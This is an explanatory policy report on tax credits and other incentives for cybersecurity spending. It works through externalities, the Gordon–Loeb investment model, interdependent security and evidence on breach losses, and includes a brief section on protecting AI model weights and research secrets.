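# Tax incentives for cybersecurity and the protection of AI model weights

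## What security tax incentives are and what they are meant to correct

A security tax incentive is a provision of tax law that lowers a firm's tax bill when the firm spends money to protect its computers, data or buildings. Governments consider these incentives because a firm deciding how much security to buy counts its own potential losses, while a breach can also hurt its customers, its suppliers and strangers. After President Obama ordered a study of incentives for critical infrastructure in 2013, the Department of Homeland Security reviewed eight earlier proposals from government and industry in *Executive Order 13636* (2013) and found that six recommended tax credits or deductions.

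### External harm

In June 2024 hackers attacked CDK Global, whose software American car dealers use to manage sales, orders and scheduling. CDK shut down most of its systems, cutting off 15,000 dealer customers. The company paid a ransom worth about $25 million, Newser reported in *$25M Ransom Ends Cyberattack That Crippled Car Dealers*. The dealers lost far more. Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated their direct losses over three weeks at $1.02 billion, Quartz reported. AutoNation, a large dealer chain, estimated that the outage cut its earnings per share for the quarter by $1.50, the dealers' association AIADA noted in *Dealerships Lost $1.02B in Business After CDK Cyberattack, Updated AEG Study Says*.

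The billion-dollar figure probably overstates the lasting damage. Some buyers only delayed their purchases, and the trade publication WardsAuto, quoted in Calculated Risk's *July Vehicle Sales Forecast* (2024), concluded that dealers had worked around the outage and lost fewer sales than first thought. CDK's own costs must also have exceeded the ransom. But even if dealers lost only half the estimate, that was still about twenty times what CDK paid the hackers.

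External harm is damage from a breach that falls on anyone other than the breached firm. In CDK's case, it was mostly the dealers' lost business, plus the trouble to people who could not collect a car. When customers sue, demand refunds or take their business elsewhere, the firm bears some of this harm, and whatever it loses that way is no longer external. CDK had no financial reason to prevent the remaining damage.

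The size of that part varies a good deal between firms. Jaguar Land Rover halted its British factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025 after an attack that cost the country an estimated £1.9 billion and affected around 5,000 businesses. The carmaker will bear over half of that cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, produced the estimate, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion that excludes any ransom, ITPro reported. The estimate includes disruption to the company's own production, to several tiers of suppliers and to businesses downstream. The shutdown threatened to bankrupt some of those suppliers, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*. Jaguar Land Rover therefore already stood to lose roughly a billion pounds from the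 attack, so an incentive large enough to correct CDK's choice might well overpay a firm in its position.

### The instruments

The examples below use one firm, which spends $100,000 on security and pays tax on its profits at 21 percent, the US federal rate for corporations.

| Instrument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The firm subtracts the cost from its taxable income. | Deducting $100,000 lowers the tax bill by $21,000. |
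| Expensing | The firm deducts the whole cost in the year of purchase, instead of over the life of the asset. | Servers costing $100,000 save $21,000 this year, instead of $4,200 a year for five years. |
| Credit | The firm subtracts an amount from the tax it owes. | A 20 percent credit on $100,000 lowers the tax bill by $20,000. |
| Refundable credit | The government pays out in cash whatever part of the credit exceeds the tax owed. | A firm that owes $5,000 and earns a $20,000 credit pays no tax and receives $15,000. |
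| Grant | The government pays part of the cost directly, outside the tax system. | An agency sends the firm $20,000 toward a $100,000 project that it has approved. |
| Volume credit | The credit applies to all qualifying spending. | A 20 percent credit pays $20,000 on $100,000, even if the firm would have spent $80,000 anyway. |
| Incremental credit | The credit applies only to qualifying spending above a base amount. | With a base of $80,000, a 20 percent credit pays $4,000. |

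A deduction is worth more to a firm with a higher tax rate, while a credit is worth the same to every firm that owes enough tax to use it. A firm with no profits gets nothing from either that year, though tax law often lets it carry the unused amount forward. Governments can make a credit refundable so that such firms receive the unused amount as a payment.

The last two rows of the table matter a great deal for cost. Suppose the firm would have spent $80,000 without any help and the credit leads it to spend $100,000. The additional spending, meaning security spending that would not have happened without the incentive, is then $20,000. The volume credit costs the government $20,000, while the incremental credit costs it $4,000. Yet both give the firm the same incentive to spend more, because each takes 20 cents off the last dollar it decides to spend. But the incremental credit requires somebody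 to know what the firm would have spent anyway.

Credits also differ from grants in that any firm that meets the written conditions can claim a credit, while an agency picks the projects that get a grant. The US government counts the revenue it loses through special deductions and credits as "tax expenditures", and the chapter *Tax Expenditures* in the 2027 federal budget describes them as alternatives to direct spending and regulation. A dollar of credit costs the treasury as much as a dollar of grant, although the government pays money out only if the credit is refundable.

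### Why ordinary deductibility does not subsidise security

Firms can already deduct what they spend on security, which means the US government in effect pays 21 percent of the bill. It would also have paid 21 percent of any loss the spending prevents, so the deduction doesn't by itself encourage firms to spend more. Section 165(a) of the US tax code, quoted by the tax scholar Jeffrey Kahn, lets firms deduct any of the year's losses not covered by insurance or another source. Lost sales need no special rule because they already lower taxable profit.

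Suppose a security measure costs a firm *c* and is expected to save it *b* in losses, and the tax rate is *t*. Without taxes, the firm buys the measure if *b* is greater than *c*. With taxes, if the firm can deduct both the cost and any losses immediately, it buys the measure if (1 − *t*) × *b* is greater than (1 − *t*) × *c*. The factor (1 − *t*) cancels, so the firm makes the same choice at any tax rate below 100 percent.

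Suppose a security measure costs $100,000 and would spare a firm an expected $90,000 in losses. Without taxes, the firm would decline it. At a 21 percent tax rate, the measure costs $79,000 after tax and saves $71,100 after tax, so the firm would still decline. Now suppose the measure would also spare other people $50,000. Society would gain $140,000 for $100,000, but the firm doesn't receive the extra $50,000, so no change in the deduction rate would make the firm take it into account. A 20 percent credit on top of the deduction would lower the after-tax cost to $59,000, which is less than the $71,100 saved, so the firm would buy the measure. Any credit above $7,900 would be enough.

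Tax scholars have known for decades that immediate expensing in effect makes the government a partner in a firm's investments. *Government as Investor* (Morrow, 2017) explains that the government contributes a share of the capital and takes the same share of the gains and losses. Because that share is 21 percent for every project, the tax gives the firm no reason to prefer one project to another.

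The cancellation is only approximate. If the firm has to spread the deduction for its servers over five years but could deduct a breach loss immediately, the tax system slightly discourages security spending. Economists measure this kind of effect with the marginal effective tax rate, which the Congressional Research Service defines in *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* as the share of a prospective investment's return that goes to taxes over the investment's life, in present value. Spreading the deduction makes this rate positive, and expensing, or deducting the full cost immediately, brings it to about zero for an investment the firm pays for without borrowing. Pushing the rate below zero, as a subsidy does, requires either a credit or a deduction of more than the full cost. A 150 percent deduction, for instance, would save the firm an extra $10,500 on the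 $100,000 in our example, the same as a 10.5 percent credit.

Other tax effects encourage the firm to spend more on security. A very large breach can wipe out a year's profits, so the firm must wait to use the deduction for its loss, and some fines are not deductible at all. None of these effects depends much on the harm a breach does to others, so they would correct for that harm by the right amount only by coincidence.

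In the United States, proposals to let firms write off security equipment faster would add almost nothing for spending that Public Law 119-21 already covers. That law restored full expensing for equipment and for research done in the country, according to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress.

### Three reasons to act, and the one that a credit fits

Officials often start from a gap between what firms spend on security and what the government thinks they should spend. The *Measuring and Incentivizing Report* (2024) from NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, described material gaps of this kind "in some cases". But these gaps can have different causes, and the cause determines which remedy will work.

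One reason firms underinvest in security is that part of the harm from an attack falls on others, and this affects even a firm that understands its risks perfectly. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), called this underinvestment rational because the firm weighs only its private costs and benefits. Among the council's examples is the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked internet-connected devices whose makers had shipped them with factory-default passwords. In October 2016 attackers used it to overwhelm Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and for much of a day people had trouble reaching Twitter, Amazon and Netflix. The device makers had saved money on security, while other companies bore the losses. Courts seldom make the device makers cover such losses. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human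 Defenders*, note that a breached company is also rarely liable for what a leak of card numbers or personal details costs other people.

Poor information is a separate problem, because a firm that misjudges its risk will underspend even if it would bear the whole loss. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. They also report that companies tend to raise their spending sharply after an attack, and infer that their leaders had not expected an attack or had expected little damage. That inference is plausible, but a firm might also spend little because it understands the danger and knows that others will bear the losses. Murphy and Stone themselves think that spending little on security was often a reasonable bet when attacks needed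 scarce human skill, and they expect AI to make it a bad one by lowering the cost of an attack. Firms also have trouble learning from each other. The hackers who broke into Google in 2010 also hit 34 other large companies, only one of which reported it publicly, according to a think-tank report cited by the Council of Economic Advisers.

A tax credit is a poor way to correct bad information. If the $100,000 measure in the earlier example would save the firm $150,000 but its managers believe it would save only $30,000, they would need a credit of more than $55,300 before they bought it. With an accurate risk assessment, they would buy it without a subsidy and would also know which measures to choose. Disclosure rules, shared data on attacks and free assessments improve the information directly.

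The third cause is lack of cash, which chiefly affects small organisations. Murphy and Stone quote a finding that small organisations, often including providers of critical infrastructure, are short of money for cyber defence. A water company with a few dozen staff may know its risks and want to protect its customers, but still be unable to find $100,000 this year. An ordinary tax credit does little to help, because the company has to spend the money first and may owe too little tax to use the credit. Making the credit refundable helps a company that owes too little tax, but the cash still usually arrives only after it files its return. A grant or loan paid in advance, or a free government service, suits this case better.

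The remaining problem, external harm, is the one a tax credit suits. A credit lowers the price of security to the firm, and a government that knew the size of the external harm could in principle set the rate so that the firm behaved as though it bore that harm itself. In its report under the 2013 order, the Treasury Department called for something similar, with incentives scaled to the size of the underinvestment where the market's own incentives fall short. Governments can also use liability and fines, which make the firm pay for harm to others after a breach, or regulation, which can require the protection directly. Unlike liability, a credit has the weakness of rewarding spending, which does not always improve protection.

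### Model weights and research secrets

Companies that develop AI have two assets to protect, model weights and research secrets. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that hold a model's abilities, and whoever copies them can run the model without repeating the training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, has proposed five security levels for protecting weights, based on how capable an attacker each level should withstand. Research secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how that improve AI models. RAND calls them algorithmic insights, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of them can leak in a short conversation. They add that stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, while stolen secrets help a thief with enough computing power and talent to build many.

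A developer whose model weights are stolen loses sales and some of its lead over competitors. If the thief uses the model to attack computer networks, or to get help with a dangerous weapon, the damage falls on people who never dealt with the developer, and it could be far larger than the developer's loss. It is less clear that the theft of research secrets harms outsiders. When a technique that makes models cheaper to train spreads, the company that invented it loses, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as highly contested whether society as a whole does, since some of what spreads is useful. The harm to outsiders might be large or small, and they might even gain from the spread of some techniques.

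Whether a credit makes sense for these companies therefore depends on the size of the shortfall in security spending and on how much additional spending a credit would produce. This report first measures the shortfall, using the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard model of how much a firm should spend to lower the chance of a breach, and evidence on what real firms do. It then examines what past credits, deductions and grants show about additional spending. Those findings bear on the rate, base and conditions of a credit, and are needed to assess what it would do at an AI developer.

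## Working out how much security a firm leaves unbought

The firm in the earlier examples had a single security measure to accept or refuse. Real firms choose an amount, and the standard model of that choice comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model *L* is what the firm loses if attackers breach it, *z* is what it spends on extra security, and *S*(*z*) is the chance of a breach after that spending. The firm picks the *z* that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

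*S*(*z*) × *L* + *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. In symbols, −*S*′(*z*) × *L* = 1, where *S*′ is the rate at which the chance of a breach changes with spending.

Take a firm that would lose $10 million in a breach and faces a 60 percent chance of one if it spends nothing. Suppose *S*(*z*) = 0.6/(1 + *z*), with *z* in millions of dollars, so that the first million cuts the chance to 30 percent, the second to 20 percent and the third to 15 percent. The condition becomes 6/(1 + *z*)² = 1, which gives *z* = √6 − 1, or about $1.45 million. At that point the chance of a breach is 24.5 percent. Cutting it to 20 percent would cost another $550,000 but reduce the expected loss by only $450,000,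 so the firm stops at $1.45 million.

A higher chance of a breach does not always justify more spending on security. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) work through the example of an imaginary appliance maker that spends in steps of $1 million to protect databases of different value and vulnerability. On their assumptions, the firm should spend $4 million on a $100 million database with a 60 percent chance of a breach, but only $3 million on one of the same value with an 80 percent chance, because early spending on the more vulnerable database leaves little risk to remove. In one family of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, a very vulnerable system is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing.

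### The 37 percent ceiling

The model's best-known result is that, for the two families of *S* that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, about 37 percent, of the expected loss without extra security. The percentage applies to that expected loss, not to *L*. In the example, the expected loss is 60 percent of $10 million, or $6 million, so the ceiling is $2.2 million, well above the firm's $1.45 million.

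Lelarge (2012) later proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the limit holds for every *S* that is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Baryshnikov independently proved the same result, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). The condition is natural if a firm can choose among many independent protections that each stop a fixed share of attacks, and buys the best-value ones first.

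In the proof, *R* is the expected loss that remains at the optimal level of spending, and *r* is that spending divided by *R*. At that level, one more dollar lowers the expected loss by a dollar, a proportional fall of 1/*R*. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar lowered the expected loss by at least that proportion, so the expected loss with no spending must be at least e^*r* times *R*. Optimal spending is therefore at most *r*/e^*r* of the expected loss with no spending, a fraction that peaks at 1/e when *r* = 1.

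Without log-convexity the limit fails. Hausken found the first exceptions by dropping several of the original assumptions, and Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found others that keep them all. Suppose the expected loss is $6 million and the firm could remove the threat completely for $6 million, with the remaining risk falling as (1 − *z*/6)². The firm minimises 6(1 − *z*/6)² + *z* by spending $3 million, half the expected loss. Functions very close to this one meet every condition that Gordon and Loeb set. Willemson also showed that if the second derivative of *S* may jump, the best spending can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent of the expected loss. In these cases the firm can remove the threat completely, so the last dollars remove an increasing percentage of the remaining risk.

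The 37 percent figure is a maximum, so spending less than that doesn't show that a firm is underinvesting. A firm that spends 10 percent of its expected loss may be spending exactly the right amount. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think any of the families in the original paper describes a real system.

### Adding external harm

The model so far counts only the firm's own losses. In a 2015 paper, *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added an external loss, *L*ₑ, which falls on others, to the firm's private loss, *L*ₚ. The firm still minimises *S*(*z*) × *L*ₚ + *z*, but society would want it to minimise *S*(*z*) × (*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ) + *z*.

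Suppose a breach of the example firm would cost other people $5 million, in addition to the $10 million it would cost the firm. The social condition is 9/(1 + *z*)² = 1, so the firm should spend $2 million.

| | No extra security | Firm's own choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0 | $1.45m | $2.00m |
| Chance of a breach | 60% | 24.5% | 20% |
| Firm's expected loss | $6.00m | $2.45m | $2.00m |
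| Others' expected loss | $3.00m | $1.22m | $1.00m |
| Total cost to society | $9.00m | $5.12m | $5.00m |

The firm leaves $550,000 of worthwhile security unbought, more than a quarter of the ideal amount. Society would gain only about $124,000 net if the firm bought it, because most of the $550,000 would buy protection worth barely more than its price. The security the firm buys in its own interest already cuts the total cost from $9 million to $5.12 million. An incentive that cost more than $124,000 per firm to administer would do more harm than good.

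The gain from correcting underspending grows much faster than the external harm. If a breach would cost outsiders $50 million instead of $5 million, the firm would still spend $1.45 million, but the best amount for society would be $5 million. The gain from reaching that amount would be about $5.1 million, roughly forty times the gain when the external harm is $5 million. A government with a limited budget therefore has good reason to start with the few firms whose breaches would do the most damage to others.

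The 37 percent limit also applies to the socially optimal level of spending, with total loss in place of private loss. External harm therefore raises the ceiling on sensible spending by 37 percent of the expected external loss. The shortfall, however, can exceed 37 percent of the external loss. If a firm with the same kind of *S* faced an expected loss of $1 million and outsiders faced $500,000, the firm would spend nothing, while the social optimum would be $225,000, or 45 percent of the outsiders' expected loss.

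### The corrective rate

Now let the government pay a share *s* of the firm's security bill. The firm minimises *S*(*z*) × *L*ₚ + (1 − *s*) × *z*. The government wants the share that leads the firm to society's choice, and that share is the external loss divided by the total loss:

*s* = *L*ₑ / (*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ)

At this rate the firm pays *L*ₚ/(*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ) of each dollar it spends. Its expected cost is society's expected cost multiplied by that fraction, so the same spending minimises both. In the example the rate is 5/15, or one third. The firm's condition becomes 6/(1 + *z*)² = 2/3, which gives spending of $2 million.

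The formula no longer contains *S*, so a government can set the rate without knowing how well security works or whether the 37 percent limit holds. It needs only the ratio of external to private loss. The rate is right even when firms can only buy security in large steps. Jaguar Land Rover, which will bear over half the cost of its 2025 attack, would get a rate below 50 percent. A firm whose breaches cost outsiders twenty times what they cost the firm would get 95 percent. It would then pay five cents of each dollar of security spending and have little reason to haggle with its suppliers.

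If a tax credit comes on top of the ordinary deduction, it should be one third of 79 percent, or about 26 percent, because each dollar of cost or loss comes to 79 cents after tax. If the law makes the firm subtract the credit from its deduction, the credit should be the full one third.

The formula assumes that a security measure reduces private and external losses in the same proportion, but many measures don't. Good backups get a firm running again after an attack, which helps customers who depend on its service, but they don't help people whose medical records the attackers have already copied. A single rate for all of a firm's security would overpay for some measures and underpay for others. External losses are already hard to estimate for one firm, and estimating them for each measure it might buy would be harder.

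### When one firm's safety depends on another's

The external harm in the example fell on people who could do nothing about it, but often the victims are other firms making their own security decisions. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, points out that attackers use weakly protected networks as stepping stones to better-protected ones. A firm's own security spending may then give it little protection.

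Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this problem with two airlines that must decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, at a loss of $1,000. It also has a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline in a transferred bag, which nobody checks again. Screening costs $185. The numbers are unrealistic but make the arithmetic easy. Each airline faces these expected costs:

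| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | $185 | $285 |
| Do not screen | $200 | $280 |

If the other airline screens, screening costs an airline $15 less than not screening. If the other does not, screening costs $5 more, because the airline pays for it and can still lose a plane to a transferred bag. (The bottom right figure is $280, not $300, because a second bomb does no further damage.) There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does, even though the second costs each airline $95 more.

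In the bad outcome, a subsidy of slightly over $5, less than 3 percent of the cost, is enough to make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline does. Once both airlines screen, the government could withdraw the subsidy, since each would rather pay $185 than face an expected loss of $200. A subsidy may not even be necessary. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require screening and let members refuse bags from airlines that do not comply. Firms that demand a minimum standard of security from their suppliers do something similar.

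If screening cost $250, a temporary push would fail because neither airline would screen even if the other did. Yet both would be better off paying $250 than facing $280. This is the ordinary external-harm problem, which calls for a lasting subsidy or a rule. An official who sees low security throughout an industry therefore needs to know whether firms would protect themselves if they expected others to.

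Computer networks weaken the incentive to buy protection further, because one infected machine can infect all the rest. Kunreuther and Heal give a formula for this case. With the same probabilities and the same $1,000 loss, a firm would pay up to $180 for protection if it shared a network with one unprotected firm, about $77 with nine, and about $1 with 49.

This result rests on the assumption that protection stops direct attacks but not infections from inside the network. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, compared that case with one in which protection stops both. When protection stops only direct attacks, each firm that invests makes investing more attractive to the others, so adoption can tip from low to high. When it stops both, each firm that invests makes the whole network safer, which weakens the others' reason to invest.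 They found that better security technology can even lead fewer firms to adopt it. A tax credit would set off further spending in the first case, but in the second, some of the spending it produced would replace spending that other firms would otherwise have done.

### Free riding and the weakest link

How much firms rely on each other's efforts also depends on how those efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three possibilities, using the walls of a city as an illustration.

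If a city's safety depends on the total effort put into one wall, the person who gains most per unit of cost builds all of it and everyone else free rides. The builder considers only his own benefit, so the wall is too weak, and the shortfall grows with the city. Free software that thousands of companies use has the same problem, because any of them could pay to find its flaws but each would rather another did. Varian adds that the party that cares most may end up doing the work even when another could do it more cheaply. A subsidy should go to whoever can do the work at the lowest cost.

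If safety depends on the best of several walls, the result is the same, with one party building and the rest relying on it.

In the weakest-link case, attackers get in through the least secure party. No party gains by being more secure than the weakest of the others, so there is little free riding. If all the parties are identical, the best outcome they can reach on their own is also the best for society, however many of them there are, and they only need to agree on it. If they differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everybody. A uniform tax credit would then waste most of its money on firms that already exceed the minimum. Helping the weakest firm, or setting a legal standard of care that all must meet, would do more.

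### When protection moves the attack next door

This reasoning assumes that one firm's security helps other firms, or at least doesn't harm them. But a burglar who sees bars on one house may go to the next. In *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991), Shavell showed that householders acting alone value precautions partly because they divert thieves to other people, and ignore how their precautions discourage theft in general. So when thieves can see the precautions, householders may spend either more or less on them than would be best for the group.

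Whether one party's protection helps or harms others depends largely on what the attacker can observe. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. It does not make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen, so any fall in car theft that it causes benefits everyone. A visible deadbolt may only send the thief elsewhere. Hotte and Van Ypersele, in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, go further than Shavell and conclude that visible protection always harms others. This is too strong for computer security in general, where a visible defence may also protect customers' data or stop an infection from spreading.

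The corrective rate can be adjusted for diversion. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the Gordon–Loeb model to include it, and a simple version is enough here. Suppose that a share *d* of the breaches a firm prevents happen to a neighbour instead, and that each costs the neighbour and its customers *L*ₙ. The benefit to others of preventing a breach is then *L*ₑ − *d* × *L*ₙ, which replaces *L*ₑ in the formula.

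If the neighbour in the running example is an identical firm, *L*ₙ is $15 million. If one in three prevented breaches moves to the neighbour, the harm there cancels the $5 million benefit to outsiders and the right subsidy is zero. If half of them move, each breach the firm prevents does others a net harm of $2.5 million. The best spending for society is then about $1.12 million, so the firm, at $1.45 million, already spends too much, and a credit of one third would lead it to spend even more.

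There are two reasons to worry less about security that diverts attacks to other victims. Mikos argues in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* that diverting a crime can benefit society because some victims suffer much more than others. If a hospital's defences send an extortion gang to a furniture shop, society probably gains. Diversion also shrinks when everyone improves their defences together. Shavell notes that if every house on a street has bars, none can expect to send the thief next door. A tax credit that most firms take up should therefore divert fewer attacks within the country than one limited to a few firms, though attackers may still turn to firms abroad.

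No one has measured *d* well enough to put a figure on it for each kind of security, but the theory suggests a rough sorting:

| Kind of security | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|
| Preventing attackers from hijacking a firm's machines to attack third parties | Strongly helpful; the firm gains little itself |
| Blocking worms and viruses that spread automatically | Helpful; the malware does not pick another victim in response |
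| Securing software or services that many other firms rely on | Helpful; one breach could reach all of them |
| Hidden monitoring, and sharing what it finds | Helpful; attackers cannot tell whom to avoid |
| Protecting customers' personal data | Mixed; it spares the customers, but a thief may take similar data elsewhere |
| Visible defences against criminals who will take any victim | Often harmful to neighbours |

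A firm's own interest is weakest in the first row. *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (Pal, 2012) gives the example of a computer user who would happily pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk, but would pay hardly anything to stop an attacker from using the same computer against Amazon. Firms need the least encouragement in the last row, where they may even push each other into spending more. *Private Security* (Koo and Png, 1994) found that when one potential victim spends more on visible security, others have reason to follow.

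## Checking whether real firms underinvest in security

The corrective rate depends on what a breach costs the firm and what it costs everyone else. Researchers have measured the firm's own loss many times, with quite different results, but have measured other people's losses for only a handful of attacks, most of them unusually large.

### What the breached firm loses

Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, examined 12,000 incidents recorded by Advisen, a company that supplies loss data to insurers. A typical breach cost the firm about $200,000, roughly a typical company's yearly information security budget, and most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). Romanosky counted the costs of investigating the breach, notifying customers, credit monitoring and lawsuits, and compared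 the total with an estimate that businesses lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud. He concluded that firms lack a strong incentive to spend more on security, but added that they might already be "doing the right thing".

Both readings fit his numbers. A firm that expects to lose $200,000 in a breach will not pay $300,000 to prevent it, but that is underinvestment only if the breach would cost other people more than $100,000. The comparison with fraud proves little, because a security measure that saves more than it costs is worth buying no matter how much the firm loses to fraud.

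Breaches have become more expensive since then. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored, draws on a later version of the same database with over 150,000 incidents. The inflation-adjusted median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. As a share of the firm's revenue, the median loss rose from 0.08 to 0.65 percent. A typical firm's chance of an incident within a year rose from 2.5 to 9.3 percent.

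Insurance records show much lower losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed about 38,000 paid American claims for incidents since 2019 and found a median loss of $83,000. The gap probably comes from how each collection finds its incidents. Lawsuits and stock-market filings make large losses public, while insurers also see small ones. But insurers record only what a policy covers. Both sources show losses rising. The median claim rose 80 percent between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose about 23 percent.

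A firm should decide how much to spend on security using its expected loss, which depends on the mean loss rather than the median. A few enormous breaches pull the mean far above the median. In Romanosky's data the mean was about $6 million. In the Cyentia data for 2015 to 2024, the median was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million. With a 9.3 percent chance of an incident, the expected loss is $56,000 a year using the median and $1.3 million using the mean. The Gordon–Loeb model's ceiling of 37 percent would limit extra security spending to about $21,000 a year in the first case and $480,000 in the second. Neither figure suits every firm, because giant companies account for many of the largest losses. But an official who looks only at typical losses will greatly underestimate how much reason firms have to protect themselves.

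Out-of-pocket costs also leave out lost customers and a damaged reputation, which share prices should reflect. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, found that when attackers take personal financial data, shareholders lose much more than the attack's out-of-pocket cost. The retailer Target's earnings before interest and taxes, for example, fell by $1.58 billion after its breach, while costs directly related to the attack were $292 million, according to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*. However, the fall in earnings also includes the effect of anything else that went wrong for Target that year.

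Studies of how cyber incidents affect share prices disagree. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found an average fall of 0.89 percent for incidents between 2012 and 2022. The fall was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the tendency of hacked firms' shares to move together and for the volatility that incidents cause. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion, and firms in the health sector lost 5.2 percent. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) looked at 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people and found lasting falls. Larger incidents may do more damage, which would explain part of the difference.

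Company accounts show losses without relying on investor sentiment. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) matched the US listed companies hit in 338 incidents with similar companies that had not been attacked, and tracked both groups from a year before each incident to a year after. The attacked companies' spending rose and their earnings fell, and both changes persisted. Attacks therefore cause a real private loss, even where the share price barely moves.

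The choice between these measures matters a great deal for a subsidy because it changes the share of the harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose a data breach costs outsiders $100 million. They bear 91 percent of the total if the firm loses $10 million, but only 5 percent if its shareholders lose $1.9 billion. Some of what shareholders lose is also not a loss to society. When Target's customers shop elsewhere, rival stores gain, and a careful calculation would subtract that gain from the external harm.

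### What everyone else loses

The best study of losses to others is *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), which examines the NotPetya attack. Russian military intelligence released this malware against Ukraine in June 2017, hidden in accounting software that firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. It spread through Ukrainian subsidiaries into multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and halted operations for weeks. The study identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, which together lost $1.8 billion. It also identified 233 of their customers.

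The study compared those customers with firms of similar size, in the same industry and country, that did not buy from a company NotPetya had hit. The comparison is convincing because a manufacturer that shipped with Maersk had no influence over whether Maersk had an office in Ukraine. Relative to the comparison firms, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3 percent of their assets, about a quarter of the median profit in the sample. The fall was 2.9 percent of assets for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The damage did not clearly spread to the hit companies' own suppliers or to the customers' customers.

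From this, the paper calculates that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies hit directly. Customers fairly certainly lost money, but the total is much less certain. The $7.3 billion equals 1.3 percent of the customers' combined annual earnings, which the paper's summary statistics imply were about $560 billion. But the measured effect was 1.3 percent of *assets*. Applied to the customers' roughly $9 trillion of assets, it would give a loss of nearly $120 billion, which is hard to believe. The estimate is an average across firms, so a small customer counts as much as a large one, and the largest probably lost a much smaller share. The paper describes its total as conservative, but even with its method, sampling error alone gives a range of about $0.7 billion to $14 billion. Competitors whose suppliers were still working may also have gained some of the sales that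 the customers lost.

The companies that NotPetya hit did eventually bear some of this harm. In 2018 their customers became more likely to drop them as suppliers.

Attacks on hospitals cause harm that company accounts don't record. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and when it disables a hospital, patients go elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023) examined emergency visits and stroke care at one institution during a month-long attack on a separate organisation nearby. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) covered disruptive attacks on Californian hospitals from 2014 to 2020. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* reported that the attacked hospitals' admissions and emergency visits fell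 by 8 percent in the first week and by 16 to 17 percent in the second, while nearby hospitals had up to 7 percent more emergency visits. The 2024 paper also cites earlier work on an attack on four facilities, in which nearby emergency visits rose 15 percent.

The extra patients bring neighbouring hospitals revenue as well as work. The harm comes from longer waits and later treatment, and a count of visits doesn't show how many patients suffered or died as a result. These studies show that part of the harm from a hospital attack falls on outsiders, but a subsidy rate can't be derived from them.

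In the best-known official estimate for the whole economy, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2018 that malicious cyber activity had cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That total combines the victims' own losses with losses that spread to other firms. It shows that the problem is large, but not what share of the losses fell on other firms, which the victims had reason to ignore.

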